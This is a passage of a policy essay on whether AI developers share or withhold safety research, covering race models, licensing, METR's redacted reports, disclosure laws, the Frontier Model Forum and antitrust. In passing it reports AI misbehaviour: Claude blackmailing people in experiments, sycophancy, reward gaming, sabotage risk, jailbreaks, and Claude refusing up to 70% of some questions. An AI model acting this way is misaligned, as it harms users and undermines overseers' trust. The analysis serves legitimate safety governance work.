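Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies that response. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, which makes models more powerful. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. In the main scenario, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research. It takes them 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that sets everyone's share, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

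Gan then supposes that every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Two reasons to hurry disappear:

- In a race, extra research brings a developer's own arrival forward and improves its odds of winning the prize. If everyone works from the same findings, the research brings all three arrivals forward together, and nobody's odds change.
- In a race, a developer counts only a third of the danger that its research adds, but gets all the benefit of arriving earlier. Once findings are public, its contribution has a third of the effect on both the danger and the timing, so it weighs them as the whole industry would.

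The developers slow down to the same pace as under the common rule. Sharing removes the incentive to do research, and in this case losing that incentive makes the world safer.

Gan writes that publishing safety findings has "different effects" but doesn't work them out. The effects probably differ because safety research reduces danger. When sharing weakens a developer's incentive to do capability research, danger falls. When it weakens the incentive to do safety research, less of that research gets done, and wider use of the findings has to make up for the loss. In the three-developer illustration, wider use makes up for it if d is below 2 but not if d is above 2.

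Gan's model gives a reason to expect less from shared safety findings than the illustration suggests. In the model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing, so the risk falls only to 66%. This response cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk, and up to 34% when the productivity improvement is larger. Publishing safety findings would presumably have a similar effect, since it would increase what every developer knows.

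Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so there is less to gain from slowing down. The result on publication also requires everyone to publish everything immediately. Part of the race would return if developers delayed publication by a few months or if one of them kept its best results private. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. It also assumes that contributing to the shared findings has no cost of its own, which rules out ordinary free-riding.

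### Who gets paid for a safer model

A developer can keep its weights entirely secret and still not get the full value of making its model safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The example is travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

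1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over a fee.
3. Each firm decides whether to add safety training of its own, using data that suits its business.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A safer model saves each firm money, and the provider can charge more for it. But the provider has already paid for the training when the bargaining starts, and each firm keeps part of the saving. With a flat subscription, and as long as the firms still do some safety training themselves, the provider uses this fraction of the safety data that would be best for the industry's profits:

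φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its data carries over to the firms' tasks. If both are 0.5, the fraction is 0.5², or a quarter.

The firms make up this shortfall with training of their own, so the chatbots end up just as safe, but safety costs more because several firms pay separately for something the provider could have done once for all of them. When the provider does more, the firms do correspondingly less, and with enough firms the provider may do so much that they do nothing. The firms are free-riding in a sense, but they pay for the provider's work through the fee.

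The firms tend to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's profits, because a firm's training benefits only that firm, and a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The same happens in the three-developer illustration when β is 0 and d is 3. Each developer does 6 units of research, although 3 would maximise their joint profit. Competition may therefore lead companies to do more of the safety work they can keep to themselves than they would like, which benefits everyone else.

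Tsoy deals with everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. The provider can charge a fee only because it can refuse access to firms that don't pay, so the result doesn't apply to open-weight models.

### Remedies for different outputs

Different outputs have different values of β and d in the three-developer model. The β values below follow from the evidence on each output, while the d values are guesses based on how much each output improves a product that customers can compare.

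| Output | Likely β | Likely d | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | High for the idea, lower for the full result | High if the method improves the product, otherwise low | Public funding, mainly for work that customers don't reward |
| Open tools and data | Close to 1 | Low | Public funding, including for upkeep |
| Public tests | Outside the model, because wider use can spoil them | Low or negative | Limited access and new questions |
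| Private reward models and classifiers | Close to 0 | Moderate | Licences, or purchase of the data and recipe |
| Know-how | In between | Moderate | Paid training or staff loans |
| Closed weights | Close to 0 for safety, higher for ability | High | Sale of access |
| Open weights | Close to 1 for holders who keep the safety training | Low for a developer that gives its model away | Public funding for safety training before release |

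Public funding suits outputs that developers can't keep to themselves, but it can displace work they would have paid for. Suppose β is 1, d is 0, and a government pays for 4 units of research and publishes them. Each developer needs less research of its own and cuts back from 3 units to 2. Safety knowledge rises only from 9 to 10, so three quarters of the public research replaces private research.

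The money goes further if it pays for research that developers wouldn't do anyway. Trout distinguishes small improvements to established methods, such as training on human feedback, from exploratory research that may take years and help everyone. A company already has a reason to pay for stopping its model from inventing facts, because that attracts customers, but lowering a tiny chance of catastrophe attracts few. The upkeep of Inspect Evals is also work that developers wouldn't pay for anyway, since the maintainers had to ask for donations.

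The government could instead subsidize developers' own research. Tsoy finds that the firms would collectively be willing to pay the provider for more safety training but can't arrange it by bargaining one at a time. A subsidy to the provider could bring about this extra training, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. Minimum standards and fines would also increase safety training without public money, but they would reduce profits, and very strict standards could drive the provider out of the market.

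Trout proposes making developers fund shared research by legally requiring them to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer that they own together. The insurer would have good reason to fund safety research because it would have to cover the losses, and no developer could leave the others to pay for the research. Trout concedes that an insurer wouldn't fund entirely new ways of building AI if they had no bearing on its customers' existing products.

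Licences are better suited to research that a developer can keep to itself. Suppose that β is 0 and d is 2, and that each developer has done its 6 units of research. If developer A gives developer B everything it knows, B's knowledge rises from 6 to 12, a gain worth 18 to B, and A loses 2 × 6 = 12 in sales. Any price between 12 and 18 leaves both better off, and expecting that income would have given A a reason to do more research. Forcing A to share would reduce its incentive to do research. If d were 4, A would lose 24 and no price for everything it knows would suit both, though they could still agree on a licence for part of it.

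The third developer, C, loses 12 because B has become a safer competitor, and nobody compensates C. With d = 2, a government that wanted both B and C to have A's knowledge would have to pay A at least 24. B and C would each gain 18 from the knowledge and lose 12 because the other had it too, so each would pay at most 6, and public money would have to cover the remaining 12.

The scope of a licence should depend on the output. A text classifier can be useful to a buyer as it is, if its policy fits the buyer's needs. A reward model often fails to train a model built from a different base model, so the buyer would do better to pay for the preference comparisons and training recipe and build its own reward model. With closed weights, a licence has to cover the whole model, since nobody can separate the safety training from the rest.

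## Reasons to share or withhold safety research

A developer that makes an alignment discovery can sell a licence, publish the work for free or keep it to itself. An output's excludability therefore depends partly on what the developer decides to do with it.

### When publishing pays

A developer has reason to publish safety research if the value it puts on safer rivals, plus any side benefits, exceeds the combined downsides. Publishing takes effort, can lose the developer business to those rivals, and can harm it if people misuse the results.

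A developer benefits when its rivals are safer, because a disaster could hurt everyone and a scandal at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. Bostrom lists several side benefits of openness. It helps a company recruit, since researchers like to work where they can publish and show future employers what they can do. Managers can also compare their own teams' work with outside research. Publishing an idea may also make something the company owns more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and profits from its own deposits even though competitors copy the method. Similarly, a developer with more chips than its rivals would gain most from a published safety method that takes a lot of computing.

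The business a developer would lose by sharing its safety research can outweigh these reasons to share. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from 2025, suggests that a developer may want a reputation as "the only safe lab", especially among corporate customers. It may also expect stricter laws and hope to be the first company able to comply. A developer loses much less by sharing a finding that helps every developer equally, because doing so doesn't change who is ahead.

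Here are two cases with invented numbers, in millions of dollars:

| | A test for sabotage | A method that stops models from gaming their rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of safer rivals | +3 | +3 |
| Recruitment and reputation | +1 | +1 |
| Business lost to rivals | 0 | −6 |
| Effort of publishing | −1 | −1 |
| Misuse, as far as it hurts the developer | −1 | 0 |
| Total | +2 | −3 |

The developer publishes the test and keeps the method private, though it might still publish the method after a delay. If waiting six months cuts the lost business from 6 to 2 and changes nothing else, the total rises to +1.

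The public would often prefer more sharing than this, because most of the $6 million the developer loses goes to rivals and is not a loss to society. But the developer counts only the misuse that hurts its own business, so it may publish work that the public would want withheld.

### What employees say

*On closed-door AI safety research* gathers testimony from current and former staff at three developers. Its author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why. The testimony is good evidence that companies withhold research, but because it comes from only a handful of people, several of them anonymous, it is a poor basis for estimating how much they withhold.

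People who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of how much safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, who described working there in a July 2025 essay, wrote of its safety work that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, wrote that most of its research on existential risk is published, but added that the average colleague might find it harder to publish. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing safety work in general, most of which deals with practical problems such as abuse and hate speech. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback against publishing work that drew attention to existential risks.

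A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. If this is typical, published research makes safety problems look closer to being solved than they are.

A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. More recently, another researcher there said staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both were describing their own employer, so their accounts may be too favorable.

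The essay relies on an April 2025 Financial Times article by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris for its account of Google DeepMind. They reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and a review process in which authors had to convince several staff members. Former researchers told them the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

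This is probably stronger evidence than the private conversations, since reporters at a major newspaper interviewed several people. But the embargo applies to strategic papers, and the essay's summary of the article doesn't show how many safety papers count as strategic. A six-month delay also hurts rivals much more for a classifier design that stays useful for a year than for a method that stays useful for a decade.

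Paper counts alone don't show how much safety research developers withhold. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers from 2022 to 2024, including only one on model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them) and none on controlling AI systems that might have harmful aims. An empty category could mean that nobody did the work or that nobody published it, and the count left out anything the companies shared in another form, such as a blog post. The more recent count in *Whose Safety?* covers the whole field and doesn't show what share of their work developers publish.

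### Crash data from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars have faced the same choice for longer. *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises a study by Sandhaus and colleagues (April 2025), who interviewed people in the industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private advantage rather than something for the public good. One said, "I guess everybody is hoping they have the only dataset".

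They also worried that the way a company collects, stores and labels its data can reveal how its models work. The secrecy is wasteful. One interviewee described cars from many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over.

The interviews are direct evidence of a motive to withhold safety research, but that motive is probably stronger for cars than for language models. Passengers care a great deal about crashes, and a company can't put its cars on the road until it has shown that they are safe. A developer can sell a language model without showing that it is safe. If governments or customers began to demand proof of safety, the developer would have more reason to hide its methods for producing that proof, because they would be more valuable.

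### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The best evidence from 2026 comes from METR, an evaluation organisation that studies developers' internal data and publishes its conclusions. The developer can remove non-public information from the published version. METR can then disclose that the developer did so, and whether the conclusions depended on the removed information.

Early in the year, the information withheld from the public seemed to matter little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the text said so. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered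 a February report from Anthropic. That report had no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, such as internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used the models.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers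 would need to judge whether progress will speed up further.

METR's account is first-hand and specific, so it is much stronger evidence than the employees' testimony. It shows that the facts outsiders need to assess a risk can also be useful to a competitor. But the account concerns evidence about the pace of progress, and doesn't show that Anthropic hides methods for making models safe.

The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament when the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's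 chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

The fact that rivals would read the report is a good reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to refuse Byrne's request that a committee see it in confidence. Each additional reader does make a leak more likely, but Anthropic already accepts some of that risk. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", because it can't make public everything that bears on safety.

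### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into profitable chatbots, which paid for more capability research. Interpretability work could reveal ways to make a model more efficient. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. A reader who commented on *On closed-door AI safety research* believed that this work makes up a large share of developers' safety research and is also quite useful for capabilities.

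Keeping a safety method secret because it would speed up AI progress can be responsible. But if the developer then uses the method to speed up development of its own models, it is at least partly protecting its lead.

Secrecy can also keep information from attackers. A working jailbreak for a model already on sale is the clearest case, since anyone who reads about it can use it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that withholding a discovery achieves little if another group will soon release it, but that a delay can still help if defenders use the time. In computer security, for example, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes later.

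Another argument for withholding research is that models may be trained on it. Public test questions become less useful when developers train on them, and some researchers worry that training on ordinary papers could also do harm. If a model trains on thousands of documents saying that AI systems deceive people, it may become more likely to deceive. Alex Turner, who named this "self-fulfilling misalignment", suggests that developers filter such documents out of their training data. He doesn't think pessimists should stop sharing their views, and doubts that their silence would make a difference among trillions of words. The risk that models will train on published work is therefore a good reason to withhold test questions, but a poor reason to withhold research.

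Other motives for withholding research don't benefit the public. The essay suggests that a company might hide a safety method that is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it. A company might also hide a problem that makes it look bad. Another reader recalled that after Anthropic published experiments in which Claude blackmailed people, many news articles vilified Claude, although Anthropic was the only company openly publishing such research.

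Outsiders usually can't tell these motives apart. Whittlestone and Ovadya recommend established procedures for publication decisions, partly so that laboratories can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They also separate the questions of what to release, when, and to whom. A real danger seldom requires complete and permanent secrecy, since a developer worried about attackers could publish a method without the working attack, wait until it has fixed the flaw, or tell only other developers.

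### What secrecy costs

When developers hide safety work, each needs its own team for every problem. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, and may avoid an obvious topic because they assume somebody has already covered it. Most seriously, a rival may release a model that a hidden technique would have made safer.

*On closed-door AI safety research* concedes that secrecy may have some advantages. A rival that can't borrow safety methods has to build its own safety team. That team will understand its own methods better than borrowed ones, and the money spent on it can't go to capability research. But the rival will only do this if a law, its customers or something else forces it to care about safety. A careless developer that can't borrow safety methods may use none at all.

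Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers can't settle on good practice until they know in detail what the others do. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that companies learn about one another mainly from papers and public safety reports, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. But those documents rarely contain enough detail for a competitor to try the methods they describe on its own models.

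Outside scientists can offer a more impartial view than competitors can, because they stand to lose as much as anyone from a catastrophe but gain much less than a company's employees from faster AI development. They could also assess the evaluators, but if an evaluator publishes only its verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was rigorous or too lenient.

Another reason safety work benefits from outside scrutiny, according to Bostrom, is that it is easier to fool oneself about a system's safety than about its capabilities, which get more objective feedback. A developer that overestimates its model's programming ability will soon find out, since the programs won't run, but it may not discover that it has overestimated the model's honesty until the model does harm.

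### Can developers share safety without capability?

Bostrom judges openness by whether it is good for people alive today and whether it is good over the long run, with future generations counted equally. These standards often conflict. Publishing algorithms and source code could bring the benefits of AI sooner, which would help the present generation, but it could also make the final stage of the AI race closer, which raises the risk for everyone who might live later. Bostrom calls openness about safety measures, by contrast, "plausibly positive on both counts".

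The argument depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is eight months ahead and needs six months to make its most advanced system safe before release, which leaves two months to spare. If it publishes a method that improves only safety, it keeps its lead and the follower's model becomes safer too. If the method also saves the follower three months of capability research, the lead shrinks to five months. The leader then has to cut its safety work short or risk being overtaken.

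Bostrom therefore adds a condition, that openness about safety should not "spill over too much into other forms of openness". Whether it does depends on the output:

| Output | What a rival gets besides safety |
|---|---|
| Text of a constitution | Very little |
| Test for deception or sabotage | Very little |
| Design of a safety classifier | Little, though attackers can read it too |
| Better training on human feedback | A more helpful product |
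| Method against reward gaming | A model that does its tasks more reliably |
| Safety-tuned weights | The whole model |

The condition holds in the first three rows and fails in the last three. The outputs that fail it include some that most affect how a model behaves. An output that fails the condition may still be worth sharing. If the leader in the example had an 18-month lead, losing three months would still leave it plenty of time, and the follower's model would be safer.

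Sharing a safety method can lead rivals to develop AI faster, even if the method has no effect on capabilities. In Gan's model, developers respond to better safety research by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

Bostrom also expected safety work to be "relatively open in any case", so he thought a general move towards openness would mostly speed up other research. That expectation was reasonable in 2017, when the large companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences, but the later evidence from employees makes it doubtful. If developers now hold back a substantial amount of safety work, releasing it would be more beneficial than Bostrom assumed.

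### What disclosure laws require

Two American state laws require large developers to publish information about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a framework, and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

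Neither law requires developers to publish their techniques. A developer might explain in its framework that it uses classifiers to block questions about biological weapons, but it doesn't have to include the classifiers, the training data or enough instructions for a rival to build its own. SB 53 also allows a developer to redact trade secrets, which can easily include a valuable alignment method. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away.

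The laws are better suited to exposing hazards. *On closed-door AI safety research* says that General Motors knew a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags. The company recalled about 2.5 million cars roughly ten years later and paid compensation for 124 deaths. Drivers needed to know about the switch, but General Motors could have told them without revealing its engineering methods. Incident reports also disclose hazards, and competitors learn little from California's because they go to a state agency.

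A law could go further and require developers to publish safety research. Besides enforcement, the essay identifies two problems with this: developers might relabel safety work as capability research, or they might do less of it, which happens in the three-developer illustration when customers readily switch to a safer rival. As gentler measures, the essay suggests that governments could give tax breaks for publishing methods that demonstrably improve scores on independent safety tests, or that auditors could inspect unpublished safety research in confidence and certify companies that share the critical parts.

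Sandhaus and colleagues propose a tiered system for self-driving cars, in which companies share knowledge essential to safety and keep their competitive designs private. For AI, this system has the same difficulty as Bostrom's argument, because some methods make a model both safer and better, and somebody has to decide which tier to put them in.

### Total research transparency

Plan A, a 2026 policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, would remove that decision by requiring companies to share nearly everything. Under the plan, the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI. Its rule of total research transparency lets everyone see whatever a company's AI researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment those researchers can run. Model weights stay secret, even from the researchers, and so does customer data.

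SB 53 gives the public a description of a company's approach, and METR's access gives one evaluator a view of the evidence. Evaluators now often have to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk, then negotiate over which answers they may publish. Under Plan A, the research would be open, so outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Scientists at competing companies, who are among the people best qualified to do so, could also spot violations of the rules.

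If developers published their code and experimental records, they would lose most of the value of their secret methods, and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. The spillover share for everything in the code and records would be close to 1, for capability as well as safety research, so developers would have much less commercial reason to pay for either.

For capability research, that may be an advantage. In Gan's model, developers slow down when all of them publish their capability findings immediately. Bostrom's analysis suggests instead that equal access to algorithms makes the race closer, so that no developer can pause without falling behind. The results depend on different assumptions, as Gan assumes that every developer keeps publishing, while Bostrom considers developers that can build on shared work and then advance alone.

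Plan A relies on the international agreement to prevent this. If the agreement collapsed, each side would keep everything it had learned from the other. The race would then resume with the competitors closer together, which would leave the leader less time for safety work.

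## Sharing safety work inside a closed group

A developer that doesn't want to publish a safety finding can still share it with a few others that promise to keep it confidential. Such a group is a club in Buchanan's sense, because its members share a good and keep everyone else out. Since the group can refuse entry, it can require members to pay or to contribute findings of their own. Someone who publishes a paper can't require that of its readers, so a club looks promising as a remedy for free-riding.

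### The best size for a club

Buchanan's example was a swimming pool. Each new member helps pay for the pool but also makes it more crowded, so the club should stop admitting people once the crowding outweighs the saving. Developers that share safety findings don't crowd one another, but each new member increases the risk that the findings will leak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer on its own has findings worth 6 units. A second developer adds 3 units to the pool, a third adds 1.5, and so on, because developers often discover the same things. Each member has a 5% chance per year of letting the pool leak, and a leak makes the findings worthless, as it would for a set of held-back test questions. With n members, the expected value to each is

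v(n) = 12 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) × 0.95ⁿ

| Members | Value to each member | Gain over working alone, all members together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 14.8 |

Each member gets the most value when the club has four members, so those four would prefer not to admit anyone else. But a fifth developer would gain 3.3 by joining, while the other four would lose only 0.7 in total, so it could pay an entry fee that left everyone better off. The same is true of the sixth and seventh. An eighth would gain 2.2 while the others lost 2.7, so no fee would suit both sides. Without fees, the club is therefore smaller than is best for the developers as a group. The public would probably want it to be larger still, since people outside the industry also benefit when another developer's model becomes safer.

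A leak does less harm if it doesn't spoil the findings. A leaked training method, for example, works as well as before, and its owners lose only their lead. If the method improves only safety, the public gains from the leak.

Some safety practices need a closed group more than others. Developers can openly share how they run background checks, arrange outside audits or divide duties so that no single employee can release a model. Evaluations and alignment techniques are riskier to share, because an evaluation can alert a rival to a capability worth copying and many alignment techniques also improve the product. A closed group limits which rivals benefit, but its members also have the strongest commercial reasons to withhold such work.

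### The Frontier Model Forum

The main club of this kind is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining what members could share. Only members receive the information, which has to fit one of three categories:

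| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data and other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats of unauthorised access or manipulation | Possible attackers, their methods and signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, a model's ability to act autonomously |

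In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It planned a pilot to extend the sharing to companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier model developers.

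The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting. Voluntary sharing is continuous and goes in all directions, while in incident reporting a company notifies an authority after a particular event. The Forum warns that companies would share less if joining an exchange exposed them to new reporting duties. Members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research.

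The brief says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but gives no examples or numbers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a legal paper, had already observed that the public knew very little about how the exchange worked. The Frontier Model Forum's statements are good evidence that members share something, but they don't show how much each member contributes or whether members share their best findings. In May the Forum was still working to bring in other companies, and its news list shows no later update on the pilot.

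### Warnings or techniques?

None of the three categories explicitly mentions alignment techniques. The first comes closest, since it covers flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality". If a developer found that a certain kind of training made its model deceptive, it could presumably warn the others under this heading, but that is different from sharing a method for solving the problem.

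The phrase "enhanced safety protocols" and Anthropic's promise to share its approach to classifying conversations about nuclear weapons through the Forum both suggest that members share some solutions. Members may also use information they receive to create training data that fixes known safety gaps, but this rule doesn't oblige anyone to share a training method. A "protocol" could also be a procedure for handling an attack. Members probably exchange warnings and defences against misuse, and a new way of training a model to be honest would probably reach the others only if its owner chose to interpret the categories broadly.

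This choice of categories makes the exchange easier to sustain. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a scandal at one company can hurt them all. A developer that warns its rivals about an attack therefore loses little business. In the three-developer illustration, d is low or even negative. Successful sharing of jailbreaks is thus weak evidence that the same companies would share methods that make their products better.

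### Pooling information about distillation

Members also share an interest in stopping outsiders from distilling their models. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts.

Later testimony suggests the cooperation was narrower than the headline implies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, as saying that antitrust law had forced members to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Both accounts can be true if members compared signs of distillation but made no joint plan to stop it.

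Joint action could matter because a rival needs access to only one good model. If OpenAI blocks a network of fraudulent accounts and Anthropic doesn't, the network can still collect its training data from Claude. Each company therefore benefits when the others improve their defences. But sharing defences mainly helps members protect what they already own, so it is a poor test of whether clubs spread alignment research.

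### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Two companies can also share directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. Each gave the other access to models already on sale, but not to their weights or training methods, and relaxed some safeguards that could have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, mostly in simulated situations that gave them a chance to misbehave. It found that o3 and o4-mini, which are trained to reason before answering, were at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model from both companies except o3 showed some sycophancy.

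OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user's message conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, which reduced false statements but also made the models less useful.

The scores aren't a fair ranking, since each company knew its own models and tests much better than the other's. The exercise was more useful for finding blind spots. A developer may have trained its model, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on its own tests, and a competitor's tests can reveal problems that the developer's own tests missed. Both companies published their findings, so other developers could learn from them too, and the only exclusive part was access to the models with relaxed safeguards.

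Felstead points out that the companies tested only released models. Testing models before release could prevent harm, but it would also give a competitor an early look at a new product. Access to released models was also limited. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

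### Antitrust law

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Courts would probably apply this more lenient rule to a well-designed exchange of safety research. An agreement to pause development is riskier, because a court might see it as a plan to restrict output.

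Felstead applies this distinction to four versions of a pause after a model shows dangerous capabilities. A developer that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, and one that pauses because the law requires it runs none. A contract in which several developers promise to pause together carries the most risk. If each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails, the arrangement might still count as a joint restriction, but the developers would have a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason.

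Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter companies even from legal cooperation. The federal government, states and private plaintiffs can all sue, and damages can be three times the actual loss. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. As a result, according to Just Security, in-house lawyers have to review each proposed exchange, so a researcher who discovers a problem can't simply call a counterpart at another company. Small developers have less money and time for such reviews.

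Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, summarises four possible remedies:

| Remedy | What it would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Broaden the law on joint research | Guarantee the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss | The current law excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Create an exemption like the 2015 one for cybersecurity | Make specified kinds of sharing legal | Congress has to pass it |
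| Issue new federal guidelines | Tell companies what the agencies regard as acceptable | They don't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing |
| Ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan | Give its view before the companies act | A review can take months |

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill based on the second remedy. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) names the Frontier Model Forum as one body through which companies could share. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. It would also let companies agree to delay a risky model if they notified the Justice Department first.

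A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to reduce a covered risk. Sharing a list of jailbreaks would easily pass that test, but sharing a method that stops models from gaming their rewards might not, because the method also makes models better at their tasks. So even if the bill became law, its protection would be least certain for the alignment work that companies are most reluctant to share.

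*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By September, companies were also seeking permission to slow development together, which made the subject much more contentious. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. These objections apply most strongly to agreements to slow down, which could protect the leading companies from competition, and less to exchanges of test results.

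Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of this work. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also argues that existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests. Just Security's article takes the opposite view, but it was written by members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

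Legal fears probably discourage informal contact between researchers, but they don't explain well why developers keep techniques secret, because a developer that publishes a technique on its own has made no agreement with a competitor. Commercial motives explain the secrecy better.

### Free-riding inside the club

Checking whether members have contributed is harder in a club that exchanges knowledge than in a swimming club, which can see who has paid, because members don't know what the others have discovered and kept to themselves.

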